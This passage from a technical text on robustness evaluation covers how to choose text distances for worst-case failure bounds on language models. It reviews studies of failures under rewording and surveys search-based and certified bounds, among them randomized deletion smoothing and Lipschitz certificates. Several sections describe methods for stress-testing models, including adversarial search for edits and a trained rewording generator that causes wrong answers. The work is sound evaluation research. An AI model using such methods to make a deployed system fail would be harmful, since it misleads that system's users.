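A distance can fail the test in two ways. One is to assign large distances to harmless changes, such as rephrasing. If users then start to phrase things differently, the new distribution may lie outside the ball. The theorem still holds for every distribution inside the ball, but these users' failure rate can exceed the reported worst case. This is the more dangerous error because the published number looks reassuring and nothing in the calculation reveals the problem.

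If a distance assigns small values to changes of meaning, the bound stays valid, but the ball contains shifts that the tester never meant to cover. For example, if the model is weak on negated questions, failures on those questions may make up most of the worst-case rate, which then gives little information about rewording. Enlarging the radius to include rewordings that the distance scores as large changes makes this worse.

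Converted to Euclidean distance, the cosines from the audited check put the faithful rewording that moved furthest at 0.51 from its original and the reversal from "withhold" to "administer" at 0.28. A per-prompt limit that allows that rewording also allows the reversal. If the limit instead applies to the average distance across prompts, a radius of 0.0256 allows rewordings of that size in 5% of prompts, or reversals of that size in about 9%.

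AUROC depends only on the order of the distances, so it doesn't show this exchange rate. The tester should also report the typical distance for each kind of change.

One remedy is to exclude the reversed texts by setting their distance from the original to infinity. That requires a reliable way to judge meaning, and it removes prompts that some users send, since people ask which foods are unsafe as well as which are safe. Another remedy is to limit the claim to typing errors. Character edit distance ranks these tolerably well but ranks free rewordings very poorly, so it can support a bound on failures after typing errors, as long as the tester doesn't present it as a bound on failures after rewording.

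## Testing whether failures lie close to ordinary prompts

Comparing a distance with human judgement doesn't involve running the tested model, so it can't show where the model's failures lie. The tester also needs to know whether harmless changes to a prompt that make the model fail are small under the chosen distance, and whether the risk of failure grows with the distance.

### Recording distance and failure together

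1. Take prompts that the model answers correctly. Run each one several times, so that a lucky answer doesn't count as success and a later failure isn't just chance.
2. Write variants of several kinds, such as typing errors, new formatting, rewordings and added irrelevant sentences. Have people or a separate model check that the right answer is unchanged. Keep every variant that passes, however far it lies from the original.
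3. Run the model on each variant and record whether it fails. Compute every candidate distance between the variant and its original.
4. For each prompt and each kind of change, compare every failing variant with every surviving one, and count how often the failing variant lies farther away.
5. For each kind of change, compare the average distance with the share of variants that fail.

Step 4 gives an AUROC within one prompt, which measures how well distance separates failing variants from surviving ones, instead of separating them by meaning. If a prompt has two failing and eight surviving variants of one kind, and the failing variant is farther away in 12 of the 16 comparisons, the score is 0.75. A score below 0.5 is worse than no link between distance and failure, because the failing variants are then usually closer to the prompt, and a radius wide enough to include the surviving variants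 will usually include the failing ones too.

Step 4 tests whether more of the same change is riskier. Step 5 tests whether the distance puts the risky kinds of change farther away than the safe ones. A distance can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Chest X-ray questions: single pairs and kinds of rewording

The largest collection of such pairs comes from medicine. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) had GPT-4 reword 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and kept the 92,856 rewordings that passed a check by a second language model. They ran models that take an image and a question, and recorded a flip whenever a model's yes-or-no answer to a rewording differed from its answer to the original. For example, one model answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?"

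They measured distance with BioClinicalBERT, an encoder for clinical text. Flipped pairs were 0.258 apart on average and stable pairs 0.243. Across individual pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and flipping was −0.09, so closer pairs flipped slightly less often. With this many pairs, the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen flipped pair is farther apart than a randomly chosen stable pair a little under 60% of the time.

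The picture changes when the pairs are grouped by kind of rewording:

| Kind of rewording | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Share that flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope or quantity | 0.229 | 0.057 | 10.4% |
| Synonyms | 0.237 | 0.046 | 7.7% |
| More or less specific | 0.250 | 0.048 | 7.2% |
| Sentence structure | 0.253 | 0.043 | 8.3% |
| Negation pattern | 0.274 | 0.035 | 39.4% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation of 0.89 between mean distance and flip rate across the five kinds. Recalculating the correlation from the printed rows gives 0.79, which is still high.

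Both results can hold because averaging over thousands of pairs reduces the scatter within a kind, which makes the kinds much easier to tell apart. The five means span only 0.045, about one standard deviation within a kind, so the distance of a single pair is weak evidence of which kind it belongs to.

The table's figures also suggest that, within a kind, distance barely predicts whether a pair flips. If a pair's chance of flipping depended only on its kind, the differences between kinds would still produce a correlation of 0.08 to 0.09 over single pairs, depending on how many pairs each kind contributes. The measured correlation is about the same size. Calculating the correlation within each kind directly would settle the question.

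The positive link between distance and flip rate across kinds depends on the negation row. Without it, the correlation across the other four kinds is about −0.70, so kinds with larger distances tended to flip slightly less often. Four points are too few to establish a negative link, but they don't support a positive one.

The negation row is also the least certain. The checking model rejected 93.3% of the negation rewordings, and Sadanandan and Behzadan moved those to a separate set. Yet they count 16,714 negation patterns among the rewordings left after the check. If some of these reverse the question, for instance by asking whether a finding can be ruled out, a changed answer is correct. Flips also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which are not failures in the sense of the bound.

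Different models flipped on different questions, and the average correlation between the flips of two models was only 0.07. This limits any distance that comes from an outside encoder or from counting edits. Such a distance ranks the variants in the same order for every model, so it can't rank them well for two models that fail on different variants.

The kind of wording may matter more than the amount of change. In 158 cases where MedGemma-4B changed its answer between two wordings of a question, every pair of wordings had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a component of the model's hidden state that was active for formal clinical phrasing and nearly inactive for casual phrasing. Setting it to zero for all inputs reduced the share of questions with changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%. There is no reason to expect a general encoder to place formal and casual wordings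 far apart.

### How similarity filters affect the result

Sadanandan and Behzadan kept only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. They chose this threshold after inspecting 100 pairs and finding that those below 0.85 often differed in meaning. For vectors of length 1, the threshold limits the Euclidean distance to 0.447. Variants farther away are excluded from the data, whether or not the model failed on them.

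Cutting off the large distances weakens a correlation even if the underlying link stays the same. If the link is a straight line with even scatter, and the filter reduces the standard deviation of the distances to a fraction u of its former value, a correlation of r becomes

**r u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)**

With r = 0.30 and u = 0.5, the filtered correlation is about 0.16. By the same formula, a filtered correlation of 0.09 would correspond to an unfiltered correlation of 0.18 if the filter halved the spread. So even allowing for a strong filter, the result for single pairs wouldn't be evidence of a close link.

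The filter may have removed few pairs here. The surviving pairs average about 0.25 with a standard deviation near 0.05, so the cap is about four standard deviations above the mean. Unless the discarded pairs formed a separate cluster, few of them can have been just beyond the cap. The narrow range is probably due less to the filter than to the encoder, which places clinical questions close together, and the instruction to GPT-4 to preserve meaning.

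A filter causes a worse problem when a tester compares several distances. Filtering by an encoder's similarity narrows the range of that encoder's distance but may leave a wide range of edit distances, since a faithful rewording can replace nearly every character. The encoder then looks like a poorer predictor than it is. The filter also guarantees that every recorded failure lies within the cap, so "failures lie close to the original" is true by construction. Step 2 of the procedure therefore keeps the check on meaning separate from the distance.

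### Distances inside the tested model

The distance between hidden states is more likely to track failure, because the hidden states come from the model that fails. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tested this on 100 user requests, each with ten rewordings that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. They ran Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from 2023, on all of them and scored the answers with a reward model, a network that rates responses. They measured the Euclidean distance between the last token's hidden states after layer 20 of 40.

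The rewording of each request that got the worst answer lay farther from the original, on average, than two rewordings of the same request lay from each other. Across requests, answer quality tended to drop more when this worst rewording was farther from the original, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

The comparison of averages doesn't show that the worst rewording is unusually far away. All ten rewordings came from GPT-4 and may share a style that the user's request lacks, which would put even the harmless ones farther from the original than from one another. The right test is to compare the worst rewording's distance from the original with the distances of the other nine. The rank correlation avoids this problem, but it compares different requests, so it doesn't show which of ten rewordings of one request is most likely to fail. Fu and Barez also report that earlier work on the same requests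 could barely detect the worst rewordings from other internal signals, such as how predictable the text was to the model.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, did make the comparison within a question. They tested models on 500 multiple-choice exam questions rewritten in six ways, such as with emphatic sentence structures or added distractions, and kept only the questions whose original version the model answered correctly. Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1%) and Gemma 4 31B on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

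They compared distance with a simpler predictor, the answer margin. A model scores each option before choosing, and the margin is the score of the correct option minus that of the highest-scoring wrong option, measured on the original question. A small margin means the model nearly got the original question wrong. They added two measures of the rewrite's effect. Displacement is the distance between the hidden states of the original and the rewrite at a chosen layer, and gain is how much that distance grows or shrinks by a later layer. They trained each predictor on some questions and kinds of rewrite and tested it on others.

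| Predictor | AUROC, Qwen3-32B | AUROC, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Margin, displacement and gain | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The margin alone is a strong predictor even though it doesn't depend on the rewrite, so much of the risk comes from the original prompt. This gives the tester another way to check a distance, since failures found for small-margin prompts should lie closer than those found for large-margin prompts.

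To control for the prompt, Hu and colleagues took the 92 questions on which Qwen3-32B failed under some rewrites and succeeded under others, and compared failing and surviving rewrites of the same question. Across 625 such pairs, the failing rewrite had the larger displacement in 68.0%, the larger gain in 77.8%, and the larger sum of the two in 81.4%. A predictor that used only the kind of rewrite was right in 62.1%. Distance therefore adds some information about which rewrites of a question fail, but displacement alone predicts failure only slightly better than the kind of rewrite does.

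These figures overstate how well a distance between texts works. For Qwen3-32B, the best score used hidden states at layers 52 and 54 of 64, close to the output. The final hidden state determines which option the model chooses, so a large displacement late in the network may partly be the change of answer itself. In the first half of the network, displacement added little information beyond the margin.

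A second set of questions, on reading and logic, gave a less favourable result. Qwen3-32B failed on 15 of 604 rewrites, and the margin alone predicted these failures better than the original three-part score, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.926. A version of the score that used the displacements at both layers instead of their ratio reached 0.978, but Hu and colleagues developed it after seeing the first result. All three figures are imprecise because there were so few failures.

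Some of the exam rewrites may also have changed the task. An AI-assisted audit of 600 of them rejected every example from three of the six kinds for this reason. The three-part score still had an AUROC of 0.953 on the accepted rewrites of questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, but that subset contained only 19 failures and overlapped the data used to fit the score.

No distance can predict failure perfectly, because a distance records how far the hidden state moved but not in which direction. Hu and colleagues showed that direction matters in two further experiments on 72 failing rewrites. Moving the hidden state halfway back towards that of the original question restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases. Moving it by the same length in a random direction did so in 2.8%.

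They also rotated the answer options through four orders on a new set of logic questions. Among questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in the original wording under all four orders, 32 rewrites caused a failure in at least one order. Of these, 28 failed in only one order and none failed in all four. So reordering the options can be enough to turn a failing prompt into one the model answers correctly. The failure set seems to consist partly of isolated texts, and a prompt's distance to failure can be short even if most nearby texts are safe.

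### Surface changes that strong models withstand

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) graded changes by a measure close to an edit distance. The size of a change is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of characters that a matching algorithm pairs up between the two texts and T is their combined length. The algorithm matches three characters between "dose" and "does", so the size is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25.

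The tests started from 100 grade-school arithmetic problems. A language model altered each one in several ways, and automatic checks confirmed that the numbers and the answer were unchanged. Golsefid sorted the variants into five levels by the actual size of the change, with separate level boundaries for each kind of change. Unlike a similarity filter, sorting keeps the large changes and shows how many there are. The table gives the lowest level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

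| Kind of change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | none | none | none | none |
| Typing noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Longer context | none | none | 3 | none |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, withstood all five kinds of change up to the highest level. They failed so rarely that the number of characters changed predicted almost nothing. The weaker models were each vulnerable to particular kinds of change and did not all start failing at the same point. Irrelevant sentences pushed gpt-4o-mini below the threshold even at the mildest level, while the smaller phi4-mini could handle irrelevant sentences but not typing noise.

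In the study, o4-mini's overall accuracy falls from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5. The drop comes from the questions with an impossible premise that level 5 includes, not from the size of the change. These questions have no right answer, but the models usually calculated one anyway. Plotting only overall accuracy against level would therefore show a link between size and failure that is absent for the harmless changes.

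The problems are easy for strong models, and all four models date from 2024 or 2025. Harder mathematics leaves more room for failure. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) altered 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students and tested 18 models. Some versions only renamed the variables, while others changed the setting and the answer but kept the plan of the proof.

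When only the names changed, the typical model failed on 40% of the problems it had solved in their original form. When the setting changed, it failed on 70%. The median drop in overall accuracy was 2.1 points for the strongest kind of renaming and 10.3 points for the new settings. Each model attempted each problem only once, and it would probably have missed some of the solved problems if it had tried the same text again. A tester needs to run the original problems repeatedly to subtract this effect.

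Hao and colleagues compared kinds of change rather than distances, but their examples show how edit counts could rank renaming a variable as a larger change than altering the mathematics. In a problem about a buoy made of two cones, one renaming replaces the radius r with "qzxwvtnp", which takes eight character edits each time the variable appears. Making the buoy from one cone instead of two may take fewer edits in total, even though it changes the equation the model has to solve.

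The new problem isn't a harmless variant, so the measurement described above excludes it. If the model gets it wrong, the problem is still part of the failure set unless the tester has ruled out changes of meaning. For mathematics, the nearest failing text under an edit distance may therefore be a different problem, and testing only harmless variants would then overestimate the distance to failure.

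### Failures that rewording doesn't remove

The measurement starts from prompts that the model handles, so it doesn't cover questions that the model fails however the user phrases them. Prompts that ask those questions are already in the failure set, so their distance to it is zero under any choice of distance.

Failures close to ordinary prompts can be numerous. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reworded factual questions eight times each, dropped the rewordings that changed the meaning, and ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the rest. The model failed under every wording tried for 76% of questions in PopQA, a set about people, works and places, and for 62% in a second set, SimpleQuestions. It probably doesn't know the facts behind most of these failures, so no distance between wordings would help to predict them.

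Failures can also come from input that the user doesn't type. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored notes about a user along with a new question. The median failure rate was 53% on samples where the failure was bringing an irrelevant note into the answer, and 97% on samples where it was agreeing with the user's recorded beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. With a nominal failure rate of 97%, the worst-case rate can be at most three percentage points higher, whichever distance the tester picks.

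Pulipaka and colleagues searched for samples that cause these failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary conversations. But the results show that a tester should decide whether a "prompt" includes stored notes. If it does, the distance has to account for changes to those notes, and a check that only rewords questions doesn't test that part of the distance.

### From the average variant to the nearest failure

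A distance can predict failure well on average and still place failing texts close to many prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of variants at a distance of 0.1 fail, compared with 20% at 0.4, and that each prompt has 50 permitted variants at 0.1, which fail independently of each other. Then 64% of prompts have at least one failing variant at 0.1. The bound depends on the distance to the nearest failing text, which can be short when a prompt has many nearby variants, even if few of them fail.

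Yu and colleagues show how much trying more rewordings raises the chance of finding a failure. They trained a small language model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers, then used it on questions that the tested model had answered correctly. The table gives the share of these questions for which one rewording, or at least one of five, kept the question's meaning and led to a wrong answer.

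| Tested model and questions | One rewording | Five rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQuestions | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5, SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TruthfulQA | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5, TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Rewording causes far fewer failures in GPT-5 than in the small model, but five rewordings still produce at least one failure for about a quarter of the SimpleQuestions items. If each rewording had an independent 9.9% chance of causing a failure, that share would be 41%. The difference suggests that failures are concentrated in certain questions, which is consistent with the exam questions, where the answer margin was important.

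Some of the counted failures may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. On TruthfulQA, the automatic judge accepted 87% of single rewordings, while people accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. The difference may be due to chance. It hardly matters for a failure rate of 48%, but it could matter a great deal for GPT-5's 6.2%, because a rewording that changes the question is especially likely to produce an answer that is counted as wrong.

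Yu and colleagues also looked for features that separate failing from surviving rewordings, using Qwen2.5-3B. Changes in word count and in the depth of the sentence structure overlapped heavily between the two groups, with failing rewordings only slightly longer and more complex. A distance based on the hidden states of the question and the model's answer together did separate them. This distance is likely to be larger for failures even if the questions are equally close, because a wrong answer differs from the right one in the original pair. It depends on the answer that the tester is trying to predict, so it can't serve as a transport cost between prompts.

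### What a tester can assume about each distance

The best evidence concerns hidden states of the tested model. For Qwen3-32B, ranking rewrites of the same question by hidden-state distance places failing rewrites above surviving ones fairly well, but only at late layers, and the ranking improves when the tester also uses the gain. With an outside encoder, distance and failure on the chest X-ray questions are very weakly linked across single pairs. The link across kinds of rewrite is strong, but it depends on one kind that may include rewrites that changed the question. There is therefore little evidence for choosing a sentence encoder on the grounds that failures lie farther away.

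None of the results above test Levenshtein distance, token edits or Word Mover's Distance against model failures. Golsefid's character measure comes closest. For the two stronger models, Golsefid found no level of harmless change at which accuracy collapsed. That is encouraging for those models on easy arithmetic, but it doesn't show that edit distance predicts their remaining failures.

A tester who wants to use one of these distances has to run the measurement on the model being tested. Calculating the distances takes little compute compared with running the model, so the tester can use one set of runs for all of them. Finding enough failures takes the most compute. At Qwen3-32B's 2.5% failure rate on the logic questions, collecting 200 failing variants would take about 8,000 runs. Small-margin prompts produce failures faster, but a sample of only those prompts would understate how far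 the typical prompt lies from failure.

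## Bounding the distance to failure by search and by certificate

If a search finds a failing text 12 edits from a prompt, the prompt's distance to failure is at most 12. If a proof shows that no text within 3 edits of the prompt fails, the distance is at least 4, because edits come in whole numbers. Since shorter distances mean a higher worst-case failure rate, searches give a lower limit on that rate and proofs give an upper limit.

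### Two limits on one rate

In this invented example, the tester has both kinds of evidence.

| Share of prompts | Nearest failing text found | Range proved free of failures | Distance to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | the prompt itself | none | 0 |
| 10% | 4 edits | 1 edit | 2 to 4 |
| 38% | 12 edits | 3 edits | 4 to 12 |
| 50% | none | 5 edits | at least 6 |

With an average budget of 0.2 edits, the search results show that a shift can move 0.2/4 = 5% of prompts into failure, so the worst-case rate is at least 7%. The proofs don't rule out a shift that moves the whole 10% group, since 0.10 × 2 = 0.2, so the worst-case rate is at most 12%. At a budget of 1, the limits are 17% and 32%. The lower limit treats prompts without a known failing text as infinitely far from failure. The upper limit can use a distance of 1 for any prompt that doesn't fail, without a proof.

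Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured both bounds for small text classifiers, using a search program called Charmer and their own certificate, LipsLev, explained later in this section. The table gives failure rates, calculated from their accuracies, when each text may change by up to two characters. These rates are for the version of each classifier with the highest certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Nominal failure rate | Worst case is at least (search) | Worst case is at most (certificate) |
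|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 25.2% | 53.5% | 86.1% |
| SST-2 (film reviews, single sentences) | 30.3% | 73.9% | 98.2% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 30.4% | 47.8% | 93.2% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 2.0% | 20.7% | 24.7% |

The limits nearly meet on Fake-News and are far apart elsewhere. For a small average budget, though, they can coincide. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran the AG-News classifier on every text one edit away, and 12.7% of the test texts turned out to be exactly one edit from failure. All other correctly classified texts are then at least two edits away, and Charmer found failures at two edits for more than 15% of the test set. A budget of 0.2 moves the whole 12.7% group and, with the remaining 0.073, another 3.6% at two edits each. The worst-case rate is therefore 25.2 + 12.7 + 3.6, or about 41.6%, from above and from below. (The figures are averages over three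 training runs, and they assume that two character edits never change an article's correct topic.)

### How search effort changes the answer

A search finds the nearest failing text only among those tried, so its upper bound on the distance to failure can fall as more texts are tried. Yu and colleagues, for example, found failures on far more questions with five rewordings than with one.

Searching more thoroughly under one distance than another can distort a comparison between them. A program can generate thousands of single-character edits in a second, and their distances are known in advance. Searching by embedding distance requires a source of rewordings, an encoder run for each one, and a check that the result is a permitted text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each text within the allowed distance has an independent 1% chance of failing, whichever distance is used, and that the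 tester can try a thousand edits per prompt but only a hundred rewordings. With a limit on how far each prompt may move, the tester would report a worst-case failure rate of at least nearly 100% for edits and at least about 63% for embeddings, even though the model is equally fragile under both.

Giving each search the same number of model runs removes part of the distortion. The tester should also pool the failing texts from all the searches and compute every candidate distance for each of them. Some bias remains, because a search by character edits mostly finds texts that differ from the starting text by only a few characters. It helps to plot the lower limit against the number of runs. If the curve is still rising at the end, the true rate is probably well above the limit.

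With an average budget, searching for failures near robust prompts rarely improves the lower limit. In the invented table above, finding failures for the remaining 50% of prompts would not change the limit at a budget of 0.2, because those failures are at least 6 edits away and moving prompts in the 10% group to failures 4 edits away already uses the whole budget. Searching is more useful around prompts that the model nearly got wrong, such as those with a small answer margin in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Once the tester has a failing text, undoing its edits one at a time and rerunning the model often gives a closer one.

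Searches can be very good at short range. In every experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Charmer missed failures at one edit for at most 0.17% of the test texts. Nobody could check this at two edits, because an AG-News text has up to 85,686 neighbours at one edit and therefore billions at two.

### When the same text sometimes fails

Language models usually sample their answers, so a model can succeed on a text in one run and fail on it in the next. In this case the general duality formula uses the probability of failure on each text, and the worst-case shift may move probability to a nearby text where the model sometimes fails rather than to a distant one where it always does.

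Suppose a prompt fails 1% of the time, a text two edits away fails 30% of the time, and a text ten edits away always fails. Moving to the nearer text raises the failure probability by 0.29/2 = 0.145 per edit, and moving to the farther one raises it by 0.99/10 = 0.099 per edit. If every prompt were like this and the budget were an average of 0.2 edits per prompt, the worst case would use only the nearer texts, and the failure rate would be 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.145 = 0.039, or 3.9%. With an average budget above two edits, some prompts would move to the farther text.

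A tester might instead put a text in the failure set if it fails at least once in n runs, but the set then depends on n. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark 5 times each and then, separately, 150 times each, counting an unsafe answer as a failure.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
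| Share of answers that failed, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of answers that failed, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The average failure probability hardly changed, but the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other. Among prompts with no failure in the 5 runs, 16.0% failed at least once in the 150 runs with Qwen and 3.8% with Gemma. Some of these failures may be labelling errors, because the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers, and even a rare mistake is likely to occur at least once over 150 runs. The average probability is better for a bound because it doesn't grow with the number of runs.

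Sampling also makes a search look more successful than it is. If a tester runs 100 variants once each and every one has a failure probability of 2%, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 87%, even though no variant is worse than the others. The tester should rerun the failing variant with fresh samples and use only the new failure rate. A few runs without a failure are also weak evidence, since 5 clean runs only rule out a failure probability above 45%, at 95% confidence. With 150 clean runs, the limit is 2%.

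Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a model to predict which prompts with no failures in 5 runs would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked highest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures. Ranking prompts by their embedding similarity to prompts that had already failed did almost as well. Embeddings therefore carry some information about which questions are risky, but the experiment didn't test whether they also help identify which rewordings of a question are risky.

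### A certificate from random deletions

To prove that no text within k edits fails, one could run the model on all of them, which quickly becomes impossible. Randomized smoothing replaces the model with a version that is easier to reason about. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, developed a form of it for Levenshtein distance:

1. Delete each symbol of the input independently with probability p_del.
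2. Give the shortened copy to an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, and record its class.
3. Repeat this many times and output the class with the most votes. Call its share of the votes μ.

Suppose a user replaces r symbols. With probability p_del^r, the random deletion removes all r of them, leaving a copy made only from symbols that both texts share. In the original text, the votes against the winning class have a total share of 1 − μ. Even if all of those votes came from copies without the r symbols, a share of at least p_del^r − (1 − μ) would still be votes for the winning class. The changed text produces the same copies with the same probabilities. Its vote share for that class is therefore at least

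**μ − 1 + p_del^r**

Huang and colleagues prove that this limit also holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. The prediction can't change while the limit is at or above the decision threshold ν, which for two classes is normally 0.5. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

**r* = ⌊ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del ⌋**

where the brackets mean rounding down. With μ = 0.95, ν = 0.5 and p_del = 0.9, this is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the radius is 5. After five edits the vote share is still at least 0.54, but after six the limit is 0.48.

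The radius is larger if users make only one kind of edit. With the same numbers, the prediction does not change under up to 21 edits if users only delete symbols, or up to 6 if they only add them. A tester can use these separate radii if the transport cost treats deletions and additions differently.

Computing μ exactly would require trying every possible deletion, so one estimates it from copies with random deletions and uses a lower confidence limit. Each certificate then holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. Among 1,000 prompts, about 50 certificates could be wrong, and an upper limit on the failure rate has to allow for that. A stricter confidence level lowers the limit on μ only slightly. If 4,000 copies all receive the same vote, the limit is 0.9993 at 95% confidence for one prompt and 0.9975 at 95% confidence for all 1,000 together.

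The deletion rate also caps the radius at log 0.5 / log p_del, even if every copy receives the same vote. The table compares this cap with the results for a classifier that labels program files as malicious or harmless, where a symbol is one byte. The classifier's accuracy without smoothing was 98.9%.

| Bytes deleted | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
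| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The medians are almost at the cap, so the deletion rate largely sets the radius. Such a high deletion rate works because program files are long, and 137 bytes was typically about 0.06% of a file. At the same rate, a 200-character prompt would keep one character on average.

### More classes and varying lengths

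RS-Del's published tests had only two classes, and its general formula ignores how the remaining votes are divided. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, bound the scores of the leading class and the runner-up separately. If the leading class has at least μ of the votes and the runner-up at most μ′, the certified radius is

**⌊ log(1 − (μ − μ′)/2) / log p_del ⌋**

This gives the same radius as before when there are two classes, but it can give a larger one when the remaining votes are split among several classes. For example, if the leading class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the radius at p_del = 0.9 is 2, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 gives 1.

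CERT-ED deletes whole words and uses RoBERTa, a transformer, as the base classifier, so its radii count word edits.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
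| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Accuracy falls most on IMDB, where a single "not" can decide whether a review is favourable. Spam-assassin has texts of about the same length but three times the radius, so the radius depends on the task as well as the length.

A word radius also gives a lower bound on the character radius. One character edit inside a word changes one word, and adding or removing a space changes at most two. A radius of 2 words therefore guarantees a radius of at least 1 character, or at least 2 if no spaces change.

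A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts, so that a long article and a short one keep roughly the same number of words. This makes the proof harder, because inserting a word now changes the deletion rate for the whole text. Compared with fixed-rate methods, the certified radius is over 50% larger on average, and accuracy is at most 2 percentage points lower. The larger radius still doesn't cover free rewording, because edit distance is only what the paper calls a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

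### A certificate from the network's weights

LipsLev needs no random copies, and its guarantee is certain rather than probable. It works with the classifier's margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival class. One edit can change the margin by at most G, a Lipschitz constant. If the margin is 4 and G is 1.5, two edits leave it at 1 or more, but a third could make it negative. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives a number of edits for each rival, and the certified radius is the smallest of these numbers.

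Abad Rocamora and colleagues find G one layer at a time for convolutional classifiers, which slide a small window along the text:

- In the embedding layer, an edit inserts, removes or replaces one character vector. The constant is the length of the longest character vector or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger.
- In a convolutional layer, one changed vector affects every window that contains it. The constant is the sum of the sizes of the weight matrices for the positions in the window.
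- In the last layer, the constant is the size of the difference between the weights of the two classes.

ERP distance, which extends edit distance to sequences of vectors, measures the change between layers. Each layer multiplies this distance by at most a constant, and G is the product of these constants. For example, if the constants are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, G is 1.5.

Ordinary training gives a G that is far too large. On SST-2, one such classifier reached 87.2% accuracy with a G of about 129, and LipsLev certified none of its predictions at one edit. Dividing each layer's output by its constant during training keeps G at 1 or below, but accuracy dropped to 66.6%, and only 7.2% of the texts were both correct and certified at one edit. On AG-News, the highest such shares were 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two, for a classifier with 74.80% accuracy. Computing the certificate took about a hundredth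 of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for running the classifier on every text one edit away.

Smoothing gives stronger results on AG-News. CERT-ED's median certified radius is 2 words, so at least half of the texts have a guaranteed radius of at least one character. Its accuracy is 93.3%, but it needs thousands of classifier runs per text and leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

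### From a radius to a failure rate

If every prompt that doesn't fail has a certified radius of k edits, each is at least k + 1 edits from failure. A shift with an average budget of δ edits per prompt can therefore move at most a share δ/(k + 1) of prompts into failure. For k = 5 and δ = 0.2, the worst-case failure rate exceeds the nominal rate by at most 0.2/6, or 3.3 percentage points. Without a certificate, the limit is 20 points.

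A tester should publish the share of prompts at each radius, particularly the share at zero, because the median radius isn't enough for this calculation. Suppose half of the prompts have a radius of 5 and the other half have no certificate, which means a radius of zero. A budget of 0.2 can all be spent on the second half at one edit per prompt, so the limit is again 20 points. If only 1% of prompts have no certificate, moving them uses 0.01 of the budget, the remaining 0.19 moves another 3.2% at six edits each, and the limit is 4.2 points.

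*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves, without individual certificates, that if each input is replaced with one random variation, the average score changes by a limited amount across a Wasserstein ball. The theorem works for any score between 0 and 1, including the probability that a grader marks a free-form answer wrong, but it covers only shifts that leave the right answer unchanged.

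Kumar and colleagues applied the theorem to images, but it combines easily with random deletion. If each word is deleted with probability p_del, one edit to a prompt changes the failure probability by at most 1 − p_del, because the edit has no effect when the edited word is deleted. An average of δ edits therefore changes the failure rate by at most δ(1 − p_del). For δ = 0.2, that is 2 percentage points if the system deletes 90% of the words and 10 if it deletes half.

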